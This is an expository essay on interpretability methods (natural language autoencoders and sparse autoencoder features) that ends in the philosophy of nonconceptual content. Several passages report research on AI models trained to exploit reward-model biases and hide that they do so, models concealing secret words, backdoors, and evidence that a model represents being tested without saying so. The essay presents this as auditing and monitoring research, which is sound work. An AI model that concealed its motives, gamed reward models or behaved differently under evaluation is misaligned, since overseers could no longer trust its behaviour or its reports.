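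In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested the descriptions at many points during training. (Mossing also worked on the original method.) One test was whether descriptions of activations from old books revealed when the books were written. Another was whether descriptions of activations from just before an answer to a maths problem named a plausible technique for solving it. Scores on both tests rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then fell, although the reconstructions kept improving up to round 500. The verbaliser was evidently able to express this information but came to include it less often. They suggest that the information may have helped the reconstructor too little to be kept in a short text.

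The recovered share doesn't show that the text is true, either. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a passage mentions King Jungjong whenever the passage is about Korean court history. The reconstructor will learn to produce an activation for Korean court history from his name, and the recovered share will be high even if most of the passages never mention him. Paraphrasing the text, even in French, wouldn't expose the error, because the reconstructor could still use the false statement.

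Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that comes close to this case. They gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible claims and gave a second a normal warm start. After full training, the first explained 0.68 of the variance and the second explained 0.70. A language model judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Denamganaï points out that nobody checked the judge's reliability, and 7.6% seems very low for the normal version. But the two reconstruction scores don't depend on the judge, and they are almost the same.

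### Editing a description

If a description is about something the network uses, changing the description should help us change what the network does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyme. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

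They changed the rhyme-related words in the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. They subtracted the original version's activation from the edited version's to get the direction from rabbit to mouse, then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half of the attempts worked. Some of the others produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model.

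The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the direction may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't name any of the numbers the model went on to write. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions also showed a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random direction had less effect. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

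### The audit of a misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with dictionary features on a practical task. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

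The auditor, another language model, could question the subject and use various tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the subject's odd habits exploited biases the subject had learned about as a known phenomenon. The team trained both the natural language autoencoder and the sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents.

With descriptions, auditors could find the root cause without access to the subject's training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the subject to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that attributed this to "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, whatever tools it was combined with. It had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that connects them.

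This is good evidence for the claim about lists, because the dictionary is a list that had no entry for a concept that mattered, while a writer with the whole of English could name it. It doesn't support the claim about phrases, because "known reward model biases" is only a four-word phrase. The dictionary's failure also wasn't inevitable, since auditors in earlier work succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included the invented documents.

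The comparison also calls for caution because the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held what the invented documents had taught. It may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training that brings out the model's latent knowledge, which is useful to an auditor wherever the knowledge is stored. But someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents has to separate what came from the activation from what came from the verbaliser's weights. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the concept of reward model bias.

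### Invented details

Descriptions often contain *confabulations*, fluent and plausible claims that are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in descriptions of ordinary text and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims that named a person or gave a quotation. The false claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of such records that the passage didn't mention.

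Users can partly guard against false claims by checking the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, because a claim that appears in several of them is more likely to be true than one that appears only once. Reconstruction quality is also weak evidence of whether claims are true. When the team deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. But the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims by, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

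A paragraph does not always give the reader more precise information than a label. If the theme is right but the details are wrong, a reader who trusts only the theme is left with a three-word label such as "Korean historical records".

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser's descriptions became vague. For a page with the music tags "indie, folk, psychedelic", the ordinary verbaliser invented an indie music blog in Washington DC, while the supervised one wrote "Music listing involving release or artist context". Labels become vague in the same way when a test rewards "mathematics" over anything more precise. A short period of supervision at the end of training worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, although the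 descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

### True and false accounts of one activation

Denamganaï tested directly whether the reconstruction score favours a true account over a false one. The experiment used a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and one activation from each of 40 real conversations. To compare two accounts of an activation, Denamganaï gave both to the reconstructor and chose the one whose rebuilt activation was closer in direction to the original.

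The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in each true account, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and kept the versions that a second check confirmed had changed in meaning. The true account won only 60.2% of comparisons against these altered versions, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error, based on 35 conversations, was 6.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result could be due to chance.

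The score is insensitive to false claims because they barely change the angle between the reconstructor's output and the true activation. That angle is typically 22 degrees. Changing one word to make a claim false moves the output by about 1.6 degrees, but mostly neither toward nor away from the true activation, so the error grows by only 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, so it lowers the score more than the false claim does.

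Denamganaï calls success against other conversations *identification* and success against false rivals *discrimination*. McCann's discrimination scoring, however, tests whether a label singles out one feature from its neighbours, which is closer to Denamganaï's identification. Neither McCann's test nor the measure of descriptive resolution includes anything like the comparison between "trademark" and "copyright".

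The experiment is limited to a single autoencoder, and it assumes that the verbaliser's own description is true. Descriptions often contain confabulations, so some of the supposedly true claims were probably false. In those cases neither option was correct, which would pull the result towards 50%. The experiment is also better evidence about the training signal than about readers, because a person who reads "trademark" in a description can see that it isn't "copyright". Denamganaï nevertheless presents the reconstructor as a generous substitute for a human monitor, because it shares the verbaliser's habits and the score uses the real activation, which people never see. For training, the result suggests that a verbaliser gains almost nothing from getting any one detail right, which would help to explain why longer training doesn't reduce confabulation.

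### Whether a good reconstruction supports an explanation

Šekrst and Geld make a more general argument, which would apply even if every statement about the input were accurate. It goes as follows:

1. Apart from the penalty on style, training scores a description only by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs to know which activation it is. It doesn't need to know what the activation does in the network.
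3. A description can make clear which activation it is about and still be wrong about what the activation does.
4. A good reconstruction therefore gives no support to a statement about what the activation does. Such a statement needs a test that it could fail, such as changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.
5. For the behaviour that auditors most want to detect, such as a hidden goal, there is usually no independent record of the truth to test against.

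For example, a description might state that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If we replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

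The first two steps follow from how the training works, and the experiments by Denamganaï and by Zhang and Turner make the third very plausible. In the deletion experiment, true claims helped the reconstruction more than false ones, which might seem to count against the fourth. Šekrst and Geld answer that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so none was about what an activation does. They add that false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones. We would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right region of activations, where true claims usually fall, rather than truth itself.

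The best reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as a source of hypotheses and check them by other means, rather than asking anyone to rely on the score. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's "real" language were Russian. The team suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Those examples are evidence of the fault even if the descriptions are unreliable.

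They used indirect checks to find out whether Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of the activation at any of those tokens referred to a test. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of responses on 10 out of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The share fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

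Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show that some state of the network differs between tests and real use, but deny that they show this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial-looking prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to the same changes in the same way. This objection seems right, and it applies to labels too, since "suspects a test" and "artificial prompt" could both fit the same activations.

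The fifth step is less secure, because researchers can sometimes establish the truth about a model's behaviour without reading its activations. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. They removed the hint and asked again to find out which wrong answers it had caused, then tested whether the descriptions revealed this. Performance improved early in training, but neither further training nor a better design raised it much, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest an easy check that uses the method from the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits the part of the description about what the activation does, turns the difference into a direction, and sees whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. It remains hard to check descriptions of hidden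 goals that nobody planted.

### Whether verbalisers only rebuild the text

A verbaliser could also get good reconstructions by copying the words the network has just read. Suppose an activation comes from the word "roots" in "the roots of the equation". If the description quotes the passage, the reconstructor, which is made from the same network, can compute a similar activation by reading it. The activation might well include the feature for plural nouns in algebra, but the description wouldn't describe that feature, so readers would have to infer it from the quoted words.

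Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance. A natural language autoencoder whose verbaliser received the activations from 12 neighbouring positions explained about 0.8, but the longest stretch of text copied into its descriptions averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 therefore doesn't prove that a description contains anything beyond the recent text.

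Denamganaï reports findings from two other studies on this side of the dispute. Anurin found that published autoencoders largely summarise their input. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions written for another, but this lost 20 to 60% of the gain from the main training. Li and colleagues found that researchers could solve existing tests of verbalisers from the text alone, and that verbalisers often report their own stored information instead of the other model's.

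The clearest evidence that the descriptions draw on more than the prompt comes from models trained to conceal a word. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested three copies of each of four open models, one trained to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The three copies received identical prompts that contained none of these words, so a verbaliser that only rebuilt the text would have described them all in the same way. Instead, the descriptions mentioned the copy's own concealed word at 12 to 25% of positions in the prompt, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalisers had been trained on the original models, so they could not have learned the concealed words beforehand.

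In a less artificial case, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the request, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original document. The document must have contained the clues, because the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could use them directly. But the descriptions made explicit something that Qwen3-8B had failed to report from them. The verbaliser may have added some of this information itself, since its warm start used summaries by a stronger model.

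These findings are compatible. Much of the recovered variance could come from the recent text, while a smaller part of the description goes beyond it. Only that smaller part is evidence about whether people have words for what a network represents, and the overall score doesn't measure its size.

### When the description leaves something out

If descriptions never mention a property of an activation, English may have no words for it, or the verbaliser may have failed to report something it could easily have named. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) produced this kind of failure on purpose in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained activation oracles on the copies' activations.

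Training an oracle on the "leaf" model can make it worse at finding "leaf". In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Simple classifiers could still detect the word inside the oracle, even when the oracle didn't include it in its answer. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to the later layers, where the oracle turns the information it has extracted into an answer.

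The layer the activation comes from also matters. Bazzani and Mossing found that for six of their secret-keeping models, the standard verbaliser named the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. A verbaliser that received activations from many layers did better on these models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. They mention models with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Such a model may be unable to say what the trigger is, even when other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and say that it didn't seem to hinder their audits. Such a case would not by itself support the claim about concepts, because a trigger can be an ordinary phrase that anyone would recognise. The limitation would then be in the model that writes the description,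 not in human language.

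## Whether features come in a fixed grain

A label can fit a feature well or badly only if a definite feature exists. Researchers usually treat the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as stand-ins for such features. But the entries change when someone trains a larger dictionary, or one of the same size from a different random start, even though the network stays the same. Some of the misfit between labels and entries may therefore come from the dictionary rather than from careless labellers or the limits of human language.

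### One entry for San Francisco, or eleven

Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one entry for San Francisco. The middle one had two entries in its place, and the largest had eleven narrower ones, a pattern called feature splitting. The label "San Francisco" would work well for the entry in the smallest dictionary, but it would fit eleven entries in the largest. The number of descriptive collisions here depends on the dictionary's size, although McCann regards collision as a property of the labels and not of the dictionary.

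Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, in a language model with only one layer. A dictionary of 512 entries had one entry for base64, a code that turns computer data into strings of letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 entries had three. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that one was active on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Letters and digits probably have separate entries because the model reads neighbouring digits as one token, so another token of digits rarely comes next. The third entry seemed to follow no rule until someone decoded the strings. All three are easy to describe in English, but a labeller who only glanced at the passages would probably have given them all the same label, "base64".

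Larger dictionaries also have entries for concepts that smaller ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake entries in the two larger dictionaries and nothing similar in the smallest. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found entries for only about 60% of them in even the largest dictionary. Concepts common in the training text were much more likely to have an entry. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the feature.

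The grain also depends on how much text each sparse code describes. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 entries and checked a random sample for high-level concepts. An entry counted if its concept appeared in at least six of ten passages that activated it strongly, and if a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could not explain it alone. When each code described one token, 17.2% of the sampled entries counted, compared with 34.8% when each code described the average activation over a longer stretch of text.

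### When a specific entry takes over

Splitting does little harm if the narrower entries together cover the old one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dictionary with one entry for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. The paper also reports a more troublesome pattern called *feature absorption*, in which a general entry remains in the dictionary but stays inactive on some of its cases because a more specific entry covers them instead.

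A small example shows why this happens. Suppose each activation has two numbers. Any word that starts with S contributes the arrow (1, 0), and the word "short" contributes (0, 1) as well. The activation for "sun" is then (1, 0) and the activation for "short" is (1, 1). Two different dictionaries can rebuild both words perfectly:

| Dictionary | Directions | Code for "sun" | Code for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
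| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2α |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41α |

The left-hand entry means "starts with S" in the separate dictionary and "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'" in the absorbed one. The sparsity penalty is lower for the absorbed dictionary because it needs one active entry for "short" instead of two. Absorption requires an encoder whose directions can differ from the decoder's, as most recent autoencoders have. The encoder direction for the left-hand entry can then be (1, −1), which has a dot product of 1 with "sun" and 0 with "short".

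Chanin and colleagues found this case in a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for Gemma 2 2B. One entry seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", where an entry for that word was active instead. The "short" entry's direction matched "starts with S" only about a fifth as closely as the general entry's did, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

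They then had the model name the first letter of "short". Setting the "short" entry to zero weakened the model's preference for the right answer far more than zeroing any other entry. When they removed the part of the entry's direction that meant "starts with S" and repeated the test, zeroing the entry had no significant effect. The "short" entry evidently supplied the first-letter information.

They also reproduced absorption in artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, absorption appeared between those two, but the autoencoder still recovered the others. In real language models, they found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their measure probably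 underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general entry is completely inactive and a single other entry has most of the effect.

A short phrase can describe a network's feature accurately even when absorption prevents it from describing the corresponding dictionary entry. The general entry for "starts with S" is active on words that start with S, except "short" and any other exceptions, and no short phrase could cover an arbitrary list of them. But the network does represent the simple property. A linear classifier trained on the activations finds it, and recognises first letters better than any dictionary entry that Chanin and colleagues tested.

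### New entries and compound entries

Leask and colleagues asked whether a sparse autoencoder of any size finds *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique (there is only one), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller units). They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

To test for completeness, they copied entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the new entry has supplied something that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. The new entries that helped were mostly those unlike any existing entry, with a cosine similarity below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two that are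 perpendicular.)

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were new, and adding them to the smallest reduced its error by almost 10%. One new entry was for the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's, compared with 0.48 on other text.

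The other entries in a larger dictionary mostly repeat information already in the smaller one, but not always by splitting it. Some resemble several of the smaller dictionary's entries at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine entries, the dictionary can instead have one for each combination, and only one is active for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

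Leask and colleagues tested whether real entries are compounds of this kind by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. This *meta-SAE* had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts labelled science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of the entry for rugby included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. A labeller looking for the subject of the passages would have no reason to mention spelling, and the label "rugby" leaves it out.

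These parts explain 55% of the variance in the directions, so they miss nearly half of what distinguishes the entries. To test whether the parts are meaningful, Leask and colleagues showed a language model the labels of an entry's parts and asked it to choose the entry from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the labels for the parts came from the entries that used them, so the labelling model may have seen the correct answer when it wrote them. The parts also closely resembled entries in an ordinary dictionary of similar size, trained directly on the network's activations, which is better evidence that they are meaningful.

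### The same training from a different start

A sparse autoencoder starts with random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much these starting weights affect the dictionary it learns. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

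The entries come in no particular order, so an algorithm paired each entry in one dictionary with a different entry in the other to maximize the average similarity. It did this once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, 30% were shared.

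Even with dictionaries from nine training runs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell as more dictionaries were added, but the way it fell suggests that some entries would remain unmatched however many were trained.

Some of the unmatched entries are easy to label. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.87 on detection. Its partner in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because its label scored well. On average, entries that appeared in more of the dictionaries had better scores. Still, someone who trained only the other dictionary would not find this entry. The information about country names might be spread over several entries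 there, or missing.

Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94% of entries when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to the smaller size of those dictionaries and partly to how they were trained. Leask and colleagues penalized the total strength of the code, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly kept a fixed number of the strongest entries and discarded the rest. Their experiments support both explanations, since dictionaries trained with a penalty agreed more often and agreement fell as dictionaries grew. Agreement also rose with longer training, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that additional data helps less and less, and that a dictionary can function well without having reproducible features.

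### Circles and curves

All these comparisons assume that a feature is a single direction, present to some degree or absent, but some properties don't fit that description. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions and can't be reduced to separate directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the activations for days of the week lie around a circle, as do those for months.

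A circle suits calculations with dates because adding days means moving around it. With seven days, each step is about 51 degrees, and five steps from Friday lead past Sunday to Wednesday. Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for such calculations. They also found that the circles represent time as continuous, which suggests that points between two days have meaning too.

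That interpretation is now disputed for weekdays. An activation for "Monday" might lie partway towards "Tuesday" because it represents a later time, or because the surrounding text has shifted the activations for all seven days together. To tell these explanations apart, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took 32,799 excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that weekday with each of the seven in turn, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. It rejects the ring in favour of separate spokes, one for each day.

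The evidence for a continuous curve is stronger in a task where the quantity has many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to keep track of the number of characters since the last line break.

The model's average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Ten entries in a dictionary of 10 million tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Neighbouring ranges overlapped like this, so two entries were usually active at once. Together, the ten entries reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each entry's direction.

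To check that the model uses the curve, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the part of the activation that represented this count with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

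### What a label for one tile means

When several dictionary entries each cover part of a circle or curve, we can think of them as tiles. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with evenly spaced directions. If the dictionary has 12 entries, each covers about a month, and if it has 120, each covers about three days.

A point halfway between two neighbouring entries needs both of them. If the angle from the point to each entry is h, then a strength of 1/(2 cos h) for each rebuilds the point exactly, so the total strength is 1/cos h. This total is what the sparsity penalty charges for:

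| Entries | Spacing | Period covered by each | Total strength halfway between two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 120° | 4 months | 2.00 |
| 12 | 30° | 1 month | 1.035 |
| 120 | 3° | 3 days | 1.0003 |

All three dictionaries can rebuild every point on the circle. The penalty always falls as entries are added, but going from 12 to 120 lowers it by less than 4%. No number of entries is the correct one, although a larger dictionary's extra entries may soon be more useful elsewhere. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues found the same family of character-count entries in dictionaries of different sizes, with only some splitting by line width. The model's count is also imprecise. Classifiers trained to read it from an early layer were typically off by about five characters, so making the tiles much finer would add little.

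Suppose a network represents the time of year with twelve tiles, each centred on the middle of a month, and we label them by month. If the March and April tiles both have a strength of 0.52, the network is representing a date around the end of March, not a weak March and a weak April. The label "March" is therefore accurate only if we also know which other tiles are active. A more informative label would be "time of year, centred on mid-March", which names the quantity as well as the position.

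Another training run might shift every tile by half a month. The entry nearest to "March" would then need a label such as "late March and early April", although the network hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose would count these as the same feature, because directions 15 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and their threshold of 0.7 would allow a difference of about six weeks. A shift around a simple circle therefore can't explain their unmatched entries, at least with twelve tiles. A shift along a curve that twists through many dimensions might explain them, because neighbouring tiles on such a curve can point in directions much further apart.

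If someone labels the 120 tiles with the names of months, ten tiles share each label. The labels then provide only 3.6 of the 6.9 bits needed to identify a tile, whereas with twelve tiles each label would identify exactly one. Human concepts can still describe the 120 tiles individually, since a label such as "4 to 6 March" would fit one of them.

### Three views of the units

One response to these problems is that networks have definite units, which better methods will find. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover a set of true features. An experiment by Chanin and colleagues offers some support, because it shows that a dictionary can be faulty even when true features exist. Their artificial data had true features by construction, and the autoencoder still got two of them wrong.

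Some entries also have a precise role. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active on the names of functions that add numbers in a computer program, including functions that add only by calling another function. When they forced it to be active while the model read a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3. This shows that the entry corresponds to something the model uses, but it doesn't show that the entry can't be split into finer ones.

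Researchers are still looking for atomic units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tries to make the idea testable, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses a framework of atomic units to argue that present dictionaries contain hidden mixtures and redundant entries. The strongest evidence against such units is that independently trained dictionaries agree less as they grow. If larger dictionaries were converging on one true set, we would expect them to agree more. But the disagreement could also come from the training, since the loss has many local minima. If true units do exist, the claim about phrases would need to be tested on them, and we would learn little about it from failures to label today's entries.

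Paulo and Belrose prefer to see features as a hierarchy, in which useful categories divide into further categories and no level is the correct one. On this view, "San Francisco" and the eleven narrower entries are all legitimate. Bussmann and colleagues built this assumption into the nested, or Matryoshka, dictionaries they proposed for language models in 2025. The first few entries have to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early entries therefore tend to be general, and later ones add detail.

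Nesting also makes absorption less likely to lower the loss. In the example with "short", suppose the entry for "starts with S" must also rebuild the activation (1, 1) by itself. It produces (1, 0) when active, with a squared error of 1, and (0, 0) when inactive, with a squared error of 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and lowers the penalty by only 0.59α, so the separate dictionary has the lower loss unless α is above 1.7.

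Wang and colleagues used a different kind of nesting in one of their 2026 designs. All 65,536 entries rebuild a passage's average activation, while the first half must also predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage. This encourages the first half to represent what the two passages have in common, such as their subject. But the designer chooses the sizes and tasks that produce the levels, so a nested dictionary can't show that the network has the same levels. Features also don't fit a simple tree in every case. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", and Bricken and colleagues had already seen entries merge as well as split when a dictionary grew. If there is no privileged level, the claim about phrases has to include a level of detail, since a phrase that is precise enough at one level will be too coarse at another.

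The third view is that the units are continuous shapes and the dictionary's entries are samples from them. Gurnee and colleagues hold a moderate version. They treat the ten entries and the curve as equivalent descriptions, but say that breaking the curve into entries imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it. Their best evidence is that one curve, described by one quantity, accounts for the ten entries and for the effect of changing the count. It is much less clear which continuous shape would contain entries like "Arabic text" or "apostrophes", and the dispute over weekdays shows that even an ordered set of points may not form a continuous ring.

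On this view, a missing human concept would be a missing name for the quantity that varies along a shape, rather than for any of its tiles. Gurnee and colleagues could plot their curve because they already had the concept of a character count, and they warn that the method becomes difficult when nobody knows what the quantity is. The most interesting case for the claim about concepts would be a curve that the network has been shown to use, but whose quantity people can't identify even after seeing examples from every part of the curve.

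## The philosophical argument that perception is finer than concepts

Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether people can perceive things they have no concepts for. Colour is the usual example, because people can distinguish far more shades than they can name.

The debate is about the *content* of mental states, meaning how they represent the world. Someone who believes that her car is in the driveway must have the concepts of a car and a driveway, because she thinks about it in those terms. A state has *nonconceptual content* if a person can be in it without having the concepts needed to state its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003, revised 2024) credits the notion to Gareth Evans, who doubted in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people have a colour concept for every shade they can distinguish. Christopher Peacocke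 developed the point in *A Study of Concepts* (1992).

### Two reds

A customer in a paint shop looks at two chips, red-27 and red-29. She can see that they differ, but she isn't a colour expert and would call both of them red. The argument runs as follows:

1. Her experience represents two different shades.
2. The most specific concept she has for either shade is "red", which applies to both.
3. If her experience had conceptual content, she would have a concept as specific as each shade it represents.
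4. Therefore her experience has nonconceptual content.

The conclusion is about what this customer has, and not about which concepts exist. The paint manufacturer may well have a concept of red-27.

Philosophers who reject the conclusion are called conceptualists. Some say that the customer has a specific concept for each shade, which she can express as "that shade". Others deny that her experience represents two exact shades. Some critics, not all of them conceptualists, accept that she can see red-27 without a concept of it, but deny that this shows anything about the kind of content her experience has.

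### Telling shades apart and recognising them

*Can We Really See a Million Colours?* (Papineau, 2015) says that people can tell apart well over a million coloured surfaces when they see them side by side in pairs. *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (Mandik, 2011) cites an estimate of about ten million, compared with eleven basic colour terms in English. Mandik points out that this comparison exaggerates the gap, because people also express colour concepts in phrases, such as "light blue".

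People are much worse at telling colours apart when the samples appear one after the other than when they appear side by side. Papineau cites work by Hamwi and Landis (1955), in which most observers could reliably judge only a few dozen colours as "same" or "different", even under ideal conditions. Picking out one of a million shades takes about 20 bits of information, compared with about 5 for one of 36.

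Identifying items presented one at a time, which psychologists call *absolute judgement*, is harder than telling two items apart. George Miller's 1956 review of such experiments put the limit for pitch at about six tones, or 2.5 bits, although people can hear very small differences between two tones.

In 1995, Diana Raffman argued that people can distinguish more shades than they can recognise because their memory is limited (as described in Abath 2005, *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities*). On her account, people recognise a colour by matching what they see with stored information about how colours look. The stored categories are much coarser than the differences people can see, probably because quick responses were more useful to our ancestors than a record of every shade. Raffman thought people might learn somewhat finer categories, but were very unlikely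 to learn to recognise shades as finely as they can distinguish them.

This evidence supports the premise that the customer has no specific concept of red-27, if having such a concept requires being able to recognise the shade. Much of the debate is about whether it does.

### "That shade"

John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as "red" or "lime". The customer can also point to a chip and think "that shade". This *demonstrative concept* is exactly as specific as what she sees, because the chip determines which shade she means. She doesn't need a million concepts in advance, since she acquires each one when she sees the shade. When she later reports only that the chip was red, she moves from a specific concept to a more general one. This loss of detail therefore doesn't show that her experience had a different kind of content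 from her report.

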